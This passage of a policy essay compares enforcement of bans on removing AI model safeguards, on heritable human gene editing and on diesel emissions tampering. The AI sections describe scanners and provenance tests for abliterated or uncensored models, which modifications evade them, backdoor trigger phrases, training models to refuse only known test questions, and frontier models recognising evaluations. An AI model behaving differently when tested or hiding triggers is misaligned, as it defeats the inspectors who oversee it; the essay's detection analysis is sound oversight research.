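where $\mu$ is a group's average position and $\sigma$ is the spread. A model passes above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2. The scanner repeats the procedure for two related contrasts, and the whole scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

Messenger tested 14 model configurations from four families. Seven had ordinary chat training, two had none, two were abliterated, and three were fine-tuned versions that their makers called uncensored. To check whether the scanner's thresholds would work on new models, Messenger set them using 13 models and classified the fourteenth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, an accuracy of 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about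 42% and 92%.

The individual scores were also uncertain. Messenger recalculated them on random resamples of the 16 prompt pairs, and the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 points wide, more than twice the distance between passing and failing. Of the 42 scores (three for each model), 26 had intervals that included the pass mark, so a different choice of prompts could have changed many of the verdicts.

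The scanner was arguably right in two of the four cases counted as errors. It failed a version of Mistral with ordinary chat training, but that model complied with 95% of the harmful requests in a separate test. It also failed an abliterated Llama model that Messenger had expected to receive only a warning, but that model complied with 93%. The other two were real errors, because the scanner passed modified models that complied with nearly all the requests.

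Messenger's scan did less well in a larger trial. Hurtado ran it on the collection of 57 modified models, and it caught 35% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Hurtado's own method caught 90%, and most of the difference probably comes from being able to compare each model with the original. Similarly, in sports drug testing, an athlete's past samples reveal more than a limit applied to everyone.

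The scan also cannot show that anyone removed a model's safeguards. The two models without chat training had the lowest scores, below 0.7, because they had never learned to refuse. Their developer had lawfully published them that way.

### Four classes of modification

Messenger sorted the modified and untrained models into four classes according to their activations. Identifying three of the classes required a second check, which compares the direction between harmless and harmful prompts with the same direction in the original model. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The inspector needs only a stored record of the original model's directions, about 50 kilobytes in size, rather than the whole original model.

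| Class | Separation score | Direction compared with the original | Scan of the file alone | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training missing or removed | Below 1.5 | Very different, or absent | Detects it | Detects it |
| Abliteration that shrinks the separation | 3.3 | Very different (similarity as low as 0.30) | Gives a warning | Detects it |
| Abliteration that preserves the separation | 4.5 | Somewhat different (average 0.84) | Misses it | Detects it, narrowly |
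| Fine-tuning that changes only the behaviour | 5.4 | Nearly the same | Misses it | Misses it |

Different forms of abliteration can leave different evidence. A Llama model had undergone the standard form, while a model from Google's Gemma family, which has a different internal design, had undergone a variant. The modified Gemma model complied with all 20 harmful requests, yet its separation score was almost the same as the original Gemma model's.

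Messenger reports that the comparison with the original caught the Gemma model, but only narrowly. A model needs a similarity of at least 0.80 to pass, and the average across the layers was about 0.84. Detection therefore depended on the layers where the similarity fell below 0.80, to 0.70 at worst. An inspector who checked only the layer the scanner normally chooses might have passed the model.

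The first class includes several models, but each of the others is based on just one. Messenger makes no claim about how common each class is among the thousands of modified models online, so a regulator cannot use the table to estimate what share of violations a scanner would miss.

### Undetected is not the same as undetectable

The only example in the last class is an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1. It complied with 97% of the harmful prompts, though Messenger elsewhere gives the figure as 19 of 20 (the discrepancy may come from counting a partial answer as half). Its separation score was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67, and the direction had hardly changed. Messenger then scanned every layer between 20% and 90% of the way through the model, in case the usual layer was a poor choice, and the score never fell below 4.

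Messenger calls this kind of change undetectable by methods that look only at activations in the middle of a model, which leaves open whether other methods could detect it. The fine-tuning may have left the model's recognition of harmful requests intact and changed later steps, close to where the model chooses its words. Messenger did not examine those steps and suggests that future scanners should. This explanation of the fine-tuning is unconfirmed because the exact training method is not public.

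A simpler test of 20 harmful prompts was enough to expose the model. Its weights must also differ from those of the original Llama, so an inspector with both files could see that somebody had changed it. The fine-tuned model is therefore closer to the cars that passed in the laboratory and failed on the road than to a gene edit that exactly matches a natural variant. With both the model and the cars, the inspector's mistake was to rely on one kind of measurement.

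### With only query access: finding the parent model

An inspector of a commercial chatbot or a bot on a messaging app can usually only send it messages, not examine the model's weights or activations. The operator may claim to have built the model from scratch, so the inspector's first task is to find out which existing model it is based on.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a modified model still tends to continue a text in the same way as its parent. The inspector sends both models the same short, random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and records how often they produce the same first word or word fragment. For $T$ prompts, the similarity is

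$$\mu = \frac{\text{number of matching answers}}{T}.$$

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the inspector needs to know how much agreement is normal. Nikolić and colleagues compared the suspect with control models that could not be its parent. They concluded that a candidate was the parent only if it matched the suspect significantly more often than every control did, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

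Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspect model matches Llama on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 410. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million tries. If the suspect matched Llama on only 430, the difference could easily be luck, and the inspector could not name a parent model.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it detected 80–90% of the models that had a parent among the candidates, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. Choosing the prompts more carefully gave similar accuracy with only 500. When the inspector already suspected a particular parent, almost every positive result was correct.

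Using more prompts revealed more of the true relationships between models, but it did not always help, because it also revealed small similarities between unrelated models, perhaps due to similar training data. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, 55% of the positive results were right in one collection of models and under 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. The controls need to include models with the same purpose as those being tested, because a medical model may resemble another medical model more than it resembles any general one.

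The test can also fail if someone has retrained a model so heavily that little of its parent's behaviour remains. Nikolić and colleagues did not try it against deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin, which a violator would have reason to make. They also tested only models with up to 4 billion weights, much smaller than the most capable open-weight models.

Even a correct result shows only that one model was derived from another. The test would identify both a hospital's fine-tune of Llama and a version with its refusals removed as descendants of Llama. But once inspectors know the original model, they can download it as a baseline, ask both models the same harmful questions and see whether the model under inspection refuses less often.

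### Asking harmful questions

This comparison is necessary because unmodified models differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. In Messenger's test of 20 such requests, the seven models with ordinary chat training complied with between 5% and 95%. Two unmodified Llama models complied with 57%. A rule that treated any rate above 50% as proof of tampering would have wrongly flagged three of the seven, including the Mistral model.

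A rate of 57% measured on only 20 questions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Messenger's software counted an answer as a refusal if certain phrases appeared near the beginning, which is quick but crude. An inspector preparing a case would need more questions and a better way to grade the answers.

A ban that covers capability unlocking would need tests of both refusals and dangerous knowledge, because a test of refusals does not measure knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. To measure compliance, it uses 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another AI model grades the answers. To measure knowledge, it uses nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless facts, which models rarely refuse to answer.

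If a model does refuse a multiple-choice question, the toolkit can still get an answer by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its first word and counting the most likely as its choice. An inspector can therefore measure much of a model's knowledge without first removing its refusals if the operator's service provides those probabilities, though many chat services show only the finished text.

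Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two results to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone strips its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score rises to 0.665, although its knowledge hasn't changed. The separate figures are more useful for enforcement, because an inspector who looked only at the product might overlook a serious case of capability unlocking. If compliance stays at 5% but knowledge rises from 40% to 70%, the score increases only from 0.02 to 0.035.

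In the Llama and Qwen families, removing safeguards increased this score more for larger models, which contain more knowledge. An inspector with limited time should therefore probably start with the largest modified models, even though small ones are more common.

### Models that behave well during the test

Volkswagen's software compared each drive with stored outlines of the official tests. A modifier could achieve something similar by training a model to refuse the questions in well-known public tests but answer other harmful questions, a risk Messenger also notes. The training would change the same weights that produce all the model's other answers, so the model would need no separate program to recognize tests. Nobody could search it for a stored copy of the test the way Contag and colleagues searched engine software for speed curves.

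As with cars, the best response is to make the test less predictable. Inspectors can write new questions, keep them secret and replace them often. A model that had learned to refuse only the published questions would probably answer many of the new ones.

A model with a secret trigger would look safe in both ordinary use and surprise tests with new questions, because it refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Ordinary driving was enough to expose the Volkswagens' emissions cheating, but an inspector testing this model would have to find the phrase. If it were four words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be $10^{16}$ combinations to try.

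Detection works much better with access to the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan compared their weight-monitoring method with one that used only queries, on five models with triggers. With false alarms held to about 2%, weight monitoring detected at least 98.7% of the prompts containing a trigger, while the query method detected between 0.3% and 32%. But a modifier who wants other people to use the model has to tell them the trigger phrase, and an inspector may find it more easily by reading a forum than by testing the model.

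The most capable models may not need special training to recognise a test. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

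The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). These findings did not concern removed safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 is not an open-weight model. But if open-weight models become as good as Mythos 5.2 at recognising tests, someone who removes a model's safeguards could train it to refuse whenever a conversation looks like an inspection. New questions would then help only if they looked like real use.

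### Screening two million models

A platform could in principle scan every model it hosts. The counts in the following hypothetical example are approximately real. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, rounded here to 2 million. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 12,360 repositories associated with safeguard removal. The example treats all of them as modified models, although 178 contain datasets. Suppose the scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

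| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 11,124 | 1,236 | 12,360 |
| Not modified | 19,876 | 1,967,764 | 1,987,640 |
| Total | 31,000 | 1,969,000 | 2,000,000 |

Only about 36% of the flags would be right because few models have had their safeguards removed, just as most athletes who fail a good blood test can be clean when few are doping. No scanner has yet reached these rates across many models. With the 90% detection and 11% false alarms that Hurtado measured on unfamiliar families, the platform would flag about 230,000 models, and 5% of those flags would be right.

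The platform could also find many of the 12,360 without a scanner, because their names or descriptions show that their safeguards have been removed. It would need the scanner mainly for unlabelled models. If it first set aside the labelled ones and another 1,000 models with their safeguards removed remained, the hypothetical scanner would catch 900 of them but wrongly flag almost 20,000 other models, so about 4% of its flags would be correct.

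Narrowing the search would help more than modestly improving the scanner. Many hosted models generate images or do other jobs where the question of refusals hardly arises. Laufer and colleagues describe tags on Hugging Face that link a fine-tuned model to its parent, and the platform could use them to select descendants of models that had refusal training. If this left 200,000 models, including all 12,360 modified ones, about 86% of the flags would be correct. But uploaders supply the tags, so a violator could leave them out, and the platform would then need a provenance test to find the parent.

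A second test could clear many of the remaining false alarms. Suppose the platform asked all 31,000 flagged models harmful questions, and this test caught 90% of the modified ones and cleared 95% of the others. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 91% of the models that failed both would be modified. In practice the errors would be related, because a lawful model that never had refusal training would fail both tests, and someone would still have to look into its history.

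The order of the tests affects how much computing time they take. At Messenger's speed of 10 to 40 seconds a scan, one graphics processor would need between eight months and two and a half years to check 2 million models, not counting the time to download them. Messenger estimates that a large test of harmful questions takes 30 to 60 minutes per model, so testing the whole collection this way would take one processor more than a century. A platform with hundreds of processors could finish the scans in days, but would want to use the questions only on models that had already failed a faster test. Messenger's times are for models with up to 9 billion weights, and larger ones would take longer.

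### Private copies

None of these checks can be run on a copy that its owner never shares. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that 41% of the modified models on Hugging Face have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good home computer without an internet connection.

Harmful text that turns up elsewhere would not help much either. The provenance test needs a model's answers to prompts that the inspector has chosen, so it cannot trace a found text to the model that wrote it. An investigator would have to find the owner some other way, perhaps through a witness or a search of the owner's computer in an unrelated case. An investigator who obtained the model file could compare it with the original, which is still available to anyone who kept a copy.

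## Controlling scientists and clinics: heritable human gene editing

Bans on heritable gene editing rely on controlling doctors, embryologists and the clinics where they work, because the child's DNA may not show what they did. The owner of an AI model can alter it alone at home and never show anyone the result, but making a gene-edited baby requires these specialists. A doctor has to collect eggs from a woman, an embryologist has to fertilise them, insert the editing tool and grow the embryos for several days, and a doctor then has to transfer one to a womb.

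Editing is one of the easier steps. Junjiu Huang first reported using CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, on human embryos in 2015. MIT Technology Review's profile of him, *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), remarks that "It was so easy." Many laboratories could probably do the same, but far fewer have patients, a supply of eggs and a doctor willing to start a pregnancy.

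### What sequencing a child could prove

Comparing a child's genome with the parents' can show that a variant is new, but not whether it arose by chance. A list of the edits that parents might want would help investigators judge how likely that is.

Suppose that a child has 60 new single-letter mutations, spread evenly over 3 billion letters, and that the list contains 1,000 single-letter changes. Each letter can change in three ways, so the chance that a child has one of the listed changes naturally is about

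$$60 \times \frac{1{,}000}{3 \times 3{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{150{,}000}.$$

Of the roughly 130 million children born worldwide each year, nearly 900 would match the list without having been edited, so screening every baby would raise many false suspicions. But if investigators already had evidence against a clinic, and a child conceived there matched the list, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

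Repairing a disease gene usually leaves weaker evidence, because most parents who carry a harmful variant also have a healthy copy to pass on. The exception is a couple whose embryos would all inherit the disorder. If they had a child without it, that would be very hard to explain without editing, provided tests confirmed the child's genetic parents. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes such couples as exceptionally rare, and they also have the best medical reason to want editing.

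Imprecise edits are easier to recognise. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Some people naturally lack 32 letters of this gene. His edits produced different insertions and deletions at the same place, so they did not match the common natural variant.

Editing can also cause mosaicism, a mixture of altered and unaltered cells that gene doping might also leave in an athlete. Mosaicism alone is weak evidence of editing. But a person normally inherits only two versions of a gene, so finding three or four, all altered at the same spot, would suggest that an editing tool had cut the DNA in several cells separately.

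Investigators would need DNA from the child and both parents to find any of this, and all three may want privacy. A court might order samples in a case already under investigation, but it would hardly do so after every birth, so the investigation has to start with something other than the child's genome.

### He Jiankui's approvals

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, with no medical licence. According to *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), he applied to a local women's and children's hospital for ethical approval in March 2017. The application stated that the babies would resist HIV, smallpox and cholera.

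Investigators from Guangdong province later found that the ethical review papers were forged. They also found that He's team had replaced volunteers' blood test results with those of healthy people to get round other rules (National Health Commission, *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research*, 2019). Shenzhen's medical ethics authorities said they had never received an application, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years*.

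He Jiankui's team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two had three babies between them. The bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu write in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that He Jiankui paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the trial confidential.

Official accounts differ on how much the clinic staff knew. The provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui asked colleagues to edit the embryos and implant them illegally. The state news agency's account of the verdict, which Sixth Tone quotes, refers to "unwitting doctors" who transferred the embryos. If that is right, controlling doctors has a serious weakness, because an edited embryo looks like any other under a microscope and a doctor can refuse to take part only if someone tells them it was edited.

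### Sixty people who knew or suspected

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist hired by He Jiankui, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Cohen reports that they included prominent scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

Several objected in private. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned He about the risk to the child, but also replied to news of the pregnancy with "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." The Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut tried to talk He out of the experiment. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, discouraged it and then advised him to get proper ethical approval. Others welcomed the plan or did nothing.

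A secret should be harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 60 people had an independent 2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 70%. With ten people it would be only 18%. But He Jiankui chose whom to tell, and people who saw respected colleagues staying quiet were probably less likely to speak up. Many also lived abroad and had no obvious official to call.

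The story came out because He had posted details of the trial on an official Chinese clinical trial registry without telling Ferrell. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the entry, and MIT Technology Review published the news on 26 November 2018, when the twins were about a month old. The Associated Press had been talking to He's team for at least seven weeks, according to Stanford Law School, and soon published its own account.

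He had planned to announce the births a month or two later, in a scientific paper and an exclusive interview. The registry entry led to an earlier disclosure, but he would probably have disclosed the births without it.

### Would an official check have found it?

Existing checks probably could not have exposed He Jiankui's embryo-editing trial before the births. The ethics review failed because someone could forge an approval, and apparently nobody at the hospitals confirmed it with the authorities. The blood tests failed in much the same way. The clinical trial registry contained a true description of the work, but a reporter acted on it before any official did. After the births, no routine medical test would have revealed the edits.

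A hospital could get approvals directly from a regulator instead of accepting a certificate from the researcher, and registry staff could search new entries for embryo editing. These checks would have made He's deception harder, but they would not detect a clinic whose owner was part of the scheme and registered nothing.

He Jiankui also wanted recognition. A clinic selling edits to wealthy parents would have good reason to keep them secret, and so would the parents. Only one such case has reached a court, but that is weak evidence of how many there have been.

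### The charge of illegal medical practice

Once the authorities knew what to look for, they had little trouble proving the case. Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers* reports that prosecutors presented documents, witnesses, expert opinions and electronic records. All three defendants pleaded guilty. On 30 December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Zhang Renli received two years in prison, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months.

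The court did not publish its full reasoning, so outsiders cannot check how strong each piece of evidence was. The authorities also banned all three for life from working in assisted reproduction and cut off their public research funding.

Finding a suitable charge was harder. A 2003 guideline already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but its penalties were mild and officials enforced it laxly. Prosecutors therefore relied on Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which at the time punished people who practised medicine without a licence. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* says many lawyers were uneasy about this because Article 336 did not mention gene editing and its "serious consequences" were still largely theoretical.

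The charge also depended on He not being a licensed doctor. Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno point out in The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid* that convicting a licensed doctor of malpractice would have required proof of death or grave harm to a patient. Harm from an edit might not appear for decades, so the law could have failed to reach the qualified people best able to do the work.

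### What each country punishes

China closed this gap with an addition to Article 336 that took effect in March 2021. Wang, Shang and Zhang (2022), in *Human Genome Editing After the "CRISPR Babies"*, translate it as applying to "whoever" implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the offender lacked a licence or broke another rule, but they must show that the circumstances were serious. Judges decide what counts as serious, because the provision doesn't define it. The maximum sentence is three years, or seven in especially serious cases.

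China's 2024 ethics guideline covers an earlier stage. It prohibits all clinical research on heritable editing but sets out conditions under which such research might one day be considered (Wei, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*, 2024). Ethics committees at research institutions review proposals (CMS, *China publishes ethical guidelines and bans human genome editing research*), so an institution that hopes to benefit from a researcher's fame is partly responsible for stopping that researcher. Zhu and Moreno wrote in 2022 that many Chinese ethics committees were formalities.

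The United States has no federal law against editing an embryo. But since late 2015, Congress's annual budget for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and gene therapies, has barred the agency from spending money to accept applications for trials that would produce a pregnancy from an edited embryo. These trials need the FDA's permission, so none can lawfully begin. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that the FDA's authority begins only when someone puts the embryo into a woman.

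This arrangement is fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. If a budget omitted the condition, the FDA could consider applications, but would not have to approve any. NPR (2025) reports that some observers thought the Trump administration might loosen the rules. The United States also has no national body that licenses fertility treatment, so officials who suspected a clinic of breaking the rules might have no routine inspections to rely on.

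In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses and inspects every clinic that creates human embryos and every laboratory that studies them. Each licence names a person responsible for what happens there. Scientists may edit embryos for research if they have a licence, but placing an altered embryo in a woman is a crime. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) gives the maximum penalty as ten years in prison.

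Inspectors can compare a clinic's records of embryos created, frozen, transferred and destroyed, and ask about any that are unaccounted for. They would not detect an edited embryo that staff had recorded as ordinary. But several people would have to cooperate to falsify the records, and each could lose their career.

South Africa has no clear rule on heritable editing. Its National Health Act prohibits reproductive cloning, but Wits University reports that lawyers disagree about whether that prohibition covers heritable editing. In 2025, the national health research ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. The council maintains that neither the Act nor the guidelines authorise editing as a therapy. A meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation but did not decide whether to permit heritable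 editing.

Japan moved from guidelines to criminal law in July 2026. Its new law also requires researchers to submit their plans to the government at least 60 days before starting, so officials can stop or change a project, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

| Country | Whom the rule binds | What it punishes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
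| China, Article 336 | Anyone | Implanting an edited embryo, up to 7 years | Police and prosecutors, after a report |
| China, 2024 guideline | Researchers and institutions | No criminal penalty of its own | Institutional ethics committees |
| United States | The FDA, and so anyone who needs its permission | Running a trial without permission | The FDA, for trials it knows about |
| United Kingdom | Anyone, with extra duties for licence holders | Placing an altered embryo in a woman, up to 10 years | A specialist licensing authority |
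| Japan | Anyone, with extra duties for researchers | Implanting an edited embryo, up to 10 years, a fine of 10 million yen, or both | Central government, from research plans |
| South Africa | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody has clear authority to approve it |

The criminal laws in the table focus on the transfer of an embryo to a womb. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a transfer is a specific act on a specific day, and it separates research from reproduction. But it could leave a gap, because someone might lawfully edit an embryo in one country, freeze it and send it to another for the transfer.

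### Companies looking for somewhere to work

Until recently, regulators could assume that no respectable business wanted to make edited babies. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR about a company that openly planned to do so. That company has since closed, and in March 2026 Tie launched another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethics review. By September it was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

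The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie has suggested state "Right to Try" laws could offer a way round the federal restrictions. These laws generally let seriously ill patients try treatments that the FDA has not approved. They probably do not cover an embryo, which is not yet a patient in the usual sense, but no court appears to have decided the question.

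A second company, Preventive, has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Its chief executive has said that American restrictions force it to look abroad, and the United Arab Emirates is on its shortlist, according to EnterpriseAM. The reporter Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately mentioned a couple interested in taking part. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and promised not to start a pregnancy until research showed that the method was safe.

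According to Cohen, He Jiankui asked a consultant in August 2017 to find investors for a business in "genetic medical tourism", based in China or perhaps Thailand. Parents could travel to such a clinic and return home pregnant. Their government could not inspect the clinic, whose doctors would have no reason to tell foreign regulators anything.

No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, but a company may need only one country where the law is vague. An older survey that Liu cites classed the rules in nine of 39 countries as ambiguous. A company could also turn to a special economic zone. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Próspera, in Honduras, already attracts drug developers with looser rules, though that concerns medicines rather than embryos.

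### Refusing recognition

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human gene editing. They also proposed denying money and academic rewards to people who edit embryos without permission, and restricting their access to equipment and materials (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In November they asked regulators, funders and journals to refuse such people any recognition, and asked governments to prevent medical tourism (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

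The moratorium has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. Bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have since argued for enforceable international rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

Restricting equipment would be difficult because fertility clinics use the same microscopes and fine needles every day, and thousands of laboratories order CRISPR materials for ordinary research. Refusing recognition seems more promising against someone like He Jiankui, who wanted a famous publication. But if journals will never publish such work and universities will always dismiss the scientist, the next scientist has less reason to disclose an experiment, and disclosure is how the authorities learned of He's. A clinic paid by parents may not care about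 journals at all.

### A total ban or a licensed exception

A total ban is simpler to enforce than a licensing system. Under a ban, any transfer of an edited embryo is illegal, whatever the parents' reason. Under a licensing system, a clinic could edit embryos for an approved disease and secretly make other changes for the same parents. Its staff and equipment would look the same either way.

A licensing authority would also have trouble checking that an edit had worked. Embryologists can test a few cells, but as Wits University explains, testing all of them would destroy the embryo. Regulators could therefore approve a clinic's procedure but could not confirm its result in the embryo that becomes a child.

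Supporters of regulated use reply that prohibition sends determined parents to places with no inspection. A licensed clinic would keep the parents' DNA sequences, record each edit and follow the children's health, giving regulators the baseline they now lack. The clinic would also have a commercial reason to report unlicensed competitors. Britain already allows one limited exception of this kind, under which licensed clinics may replace faulty mitochondria, which have their own small set of DNA, if the authority approves each patient's case.

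Demand may also grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that patients treated for a genetic disease can still pass the mutation to their children. But most could avoid this through IVF with embryo testing. Even without testing, when both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, for example, each child has a 75% chance of not having the disease.

For now, enforcement concerns seem to favor a total ban over licensing. Licensing would divert little business from illegal clinics because very few couples need editing to have a healthy child, and parents who wanted taller or cleverer children would still not qualify. That could change if editing became reliable enough for many more uses.

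### What the control depends on

Governments can control heritable gene editing because it depends on institutions they can find. China's National Health Commission has counted 645 institutions offering assisted reproduction in the country. That is a lot to inspect thoroughly, but officials can list them all, write to their directors and close any that break the rules.

Licences matter because most of the people involved have more to lose than He Jiankui did. A fertility doctor may have trained for over a decade and can lose their livelihood without going to prison. A regulator can also suspend a licence on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need, for instance if a clinic cannot explain its records. The threat of losing a licence best deters people who expect to practise for many more years, and hardly deters an outsider with private funding and a clinic abroad.

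Professional norms made many of He's confidants uncomfortable, but they mostly responded with private advice. A legal duty to report, with a confidential way to do so and protection from retaliation, would give such people a better option than asking not to be told more. These measures would be especially useful to the embryologists and nurses who handle the embryos, since they may notice an unusual procedure months before a birth.

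## Pursuing sellers when owners make the change: emissions tampering

The owner of a new diesel pickup can remove its working emission controls at home. The owner buys a file called a delete tune, loads it into the engine's computer with a plug-in device, and removes the filters and catalysts from the exhaust. The tune also stops the computer from reporting that these parts are missing, so the "check engine" light stays off. According to EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), some owners want more power or better fuel economy, and others want to avoid the cost of maintaining the controls.

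Emissions tampering by owners resembles the removal of AI safeguards more closely than Volkswagen's conduct does. Volkswagen was a single company that needed regulators' approval to keep selling cars. Hundreds of thousands of pickup owners have separately decided to remove their trucks' emissions controls, using tuning software from at least 28 manufacturers. They need no special skill or approval. An owner who keeps the old parts can refit them and reload the original software before an inspection, much as someone with an altered AI model could show an inspector a fresh download of the original.

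### Two offences in the Clean Air Act

US law has separate rules for altering a vehicle and for supplying the means to alter it. The tampering rule forbids anyone from removing or disabling an emission control. Once the vehicle has reached its first owner, the rule applies only to people who knowingly remove or disable the control.

The other rule covers aftermarket defeat devices, which are parts or software made for vehicles already approved for sale. No one may make, sell, offer or install such a product if "a principal effect" is to bypass or disable an emission control and they know or should know that buyers will use it that way. Because the effect need only be *a* principal one, a seller cannot avoid liability by pointing out that the product also adds power.

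Selling devices for emissions tampering is easier to prove on a large scale than the tampering itself. Investigators need to show what the product does and what the seller should have known, which they can do without finding any customer's truck. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each device, the same as for an individual who tampered with one vehicle, but a seller may have sold thousands of devices.

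### Counting altered trucks from sales records

The EPA's 2020 report estimated how many diesel pickups had lost all their emission controls between 2009 and 2019. Its staff used sales records from 26 companies rather than a survey of trucks. They counted each delete tune sold as one truck, because manufacturers usually lock a tune to a single vehicle so that buyers cannot share it.

For some products, the staff had sales figures only from a distributor. They assumed that the distributor accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales, and scaled up. For example, if it had sold 1,000 copies and they assumed a 50% share, they counted 2,000 trucks.

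| | Confirmed sales only | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks with controls removed | 352,109 | 557,478 |
| Share of trucks originally fitted with the controls | 9% | 15% |
| Excess nitrogen oxides over the trucks' remaining lives (tons) | 347,867 | 570,423 |
| Excess soot and other particles (tons) | 3,524 | 5,407 |

In the EPA's tests, a truck with all its emissions controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times the normal amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency calculates that the altered trucks in the higher count will together pollute as much as 9 million additional legal trucks.

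More than a third of that count comes from the scaling, and the shares behind it were rough guesses. Some buyers may also never have installed their tunes. But the staff had no sales data for 12 delete products they knew about, and they left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. The EPA did not offer the figure as a national estimate, and it is more useful as evidence that at least several hundred thousand owners had broken the rule, far too many to prosecute one by one.

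### The 2020–2023 initiative

The EPA therefore concentrated on suppliers. Between the 2020 and 2023 financial years, it concluded 172 civil cases with penalties totaling $55.5 million, an average of about $323,000 per case, according to the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which led to a combined 54 months in prison.

The EPA typically pursued companies that made or sold engine tuning software or exhaust parts, and workshops that routinely removed emissions controls. In 2023, for example, Fleece Performance agreed to pay $190,548, while Flo~Pro and Thunder Diesel agreed to pay $1.6 million. The EPA left most enforcement against vehicle owners to the states, many of which have their own laws against driving or selling altered vehicles. It trained inspectors from 26 states.

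### The case against PPEI

Power Performance Enterprises (PPEI), a Louisiana company owned by Kory Willis, was one of the best-known makers of delete tunes, which it sold through dealers and its own website. EPA's *Power Performance Enterprises, Inc., and Kory Blaine Willis, Clean Air Act Settlement* (2022) reports that between 2013 and 2018 the company sold at least 59,135 tunes and tuning devices that disabled emission controls.

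Company records and Willis's own statements took the place of truck inspections. PPEI's internal records showed that it typically sold well over $1 million of products a month. According to EPA's *PPEI and President Kory Willis Plead Guilty* (2022), Willis had said that PPEI was the biggest custom tuning company in the world and had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles. His figure is about three times the number of tunes in the civil case, perhaps because it covered more years and included lawful tunes, or because he exaggerated to attract customers.

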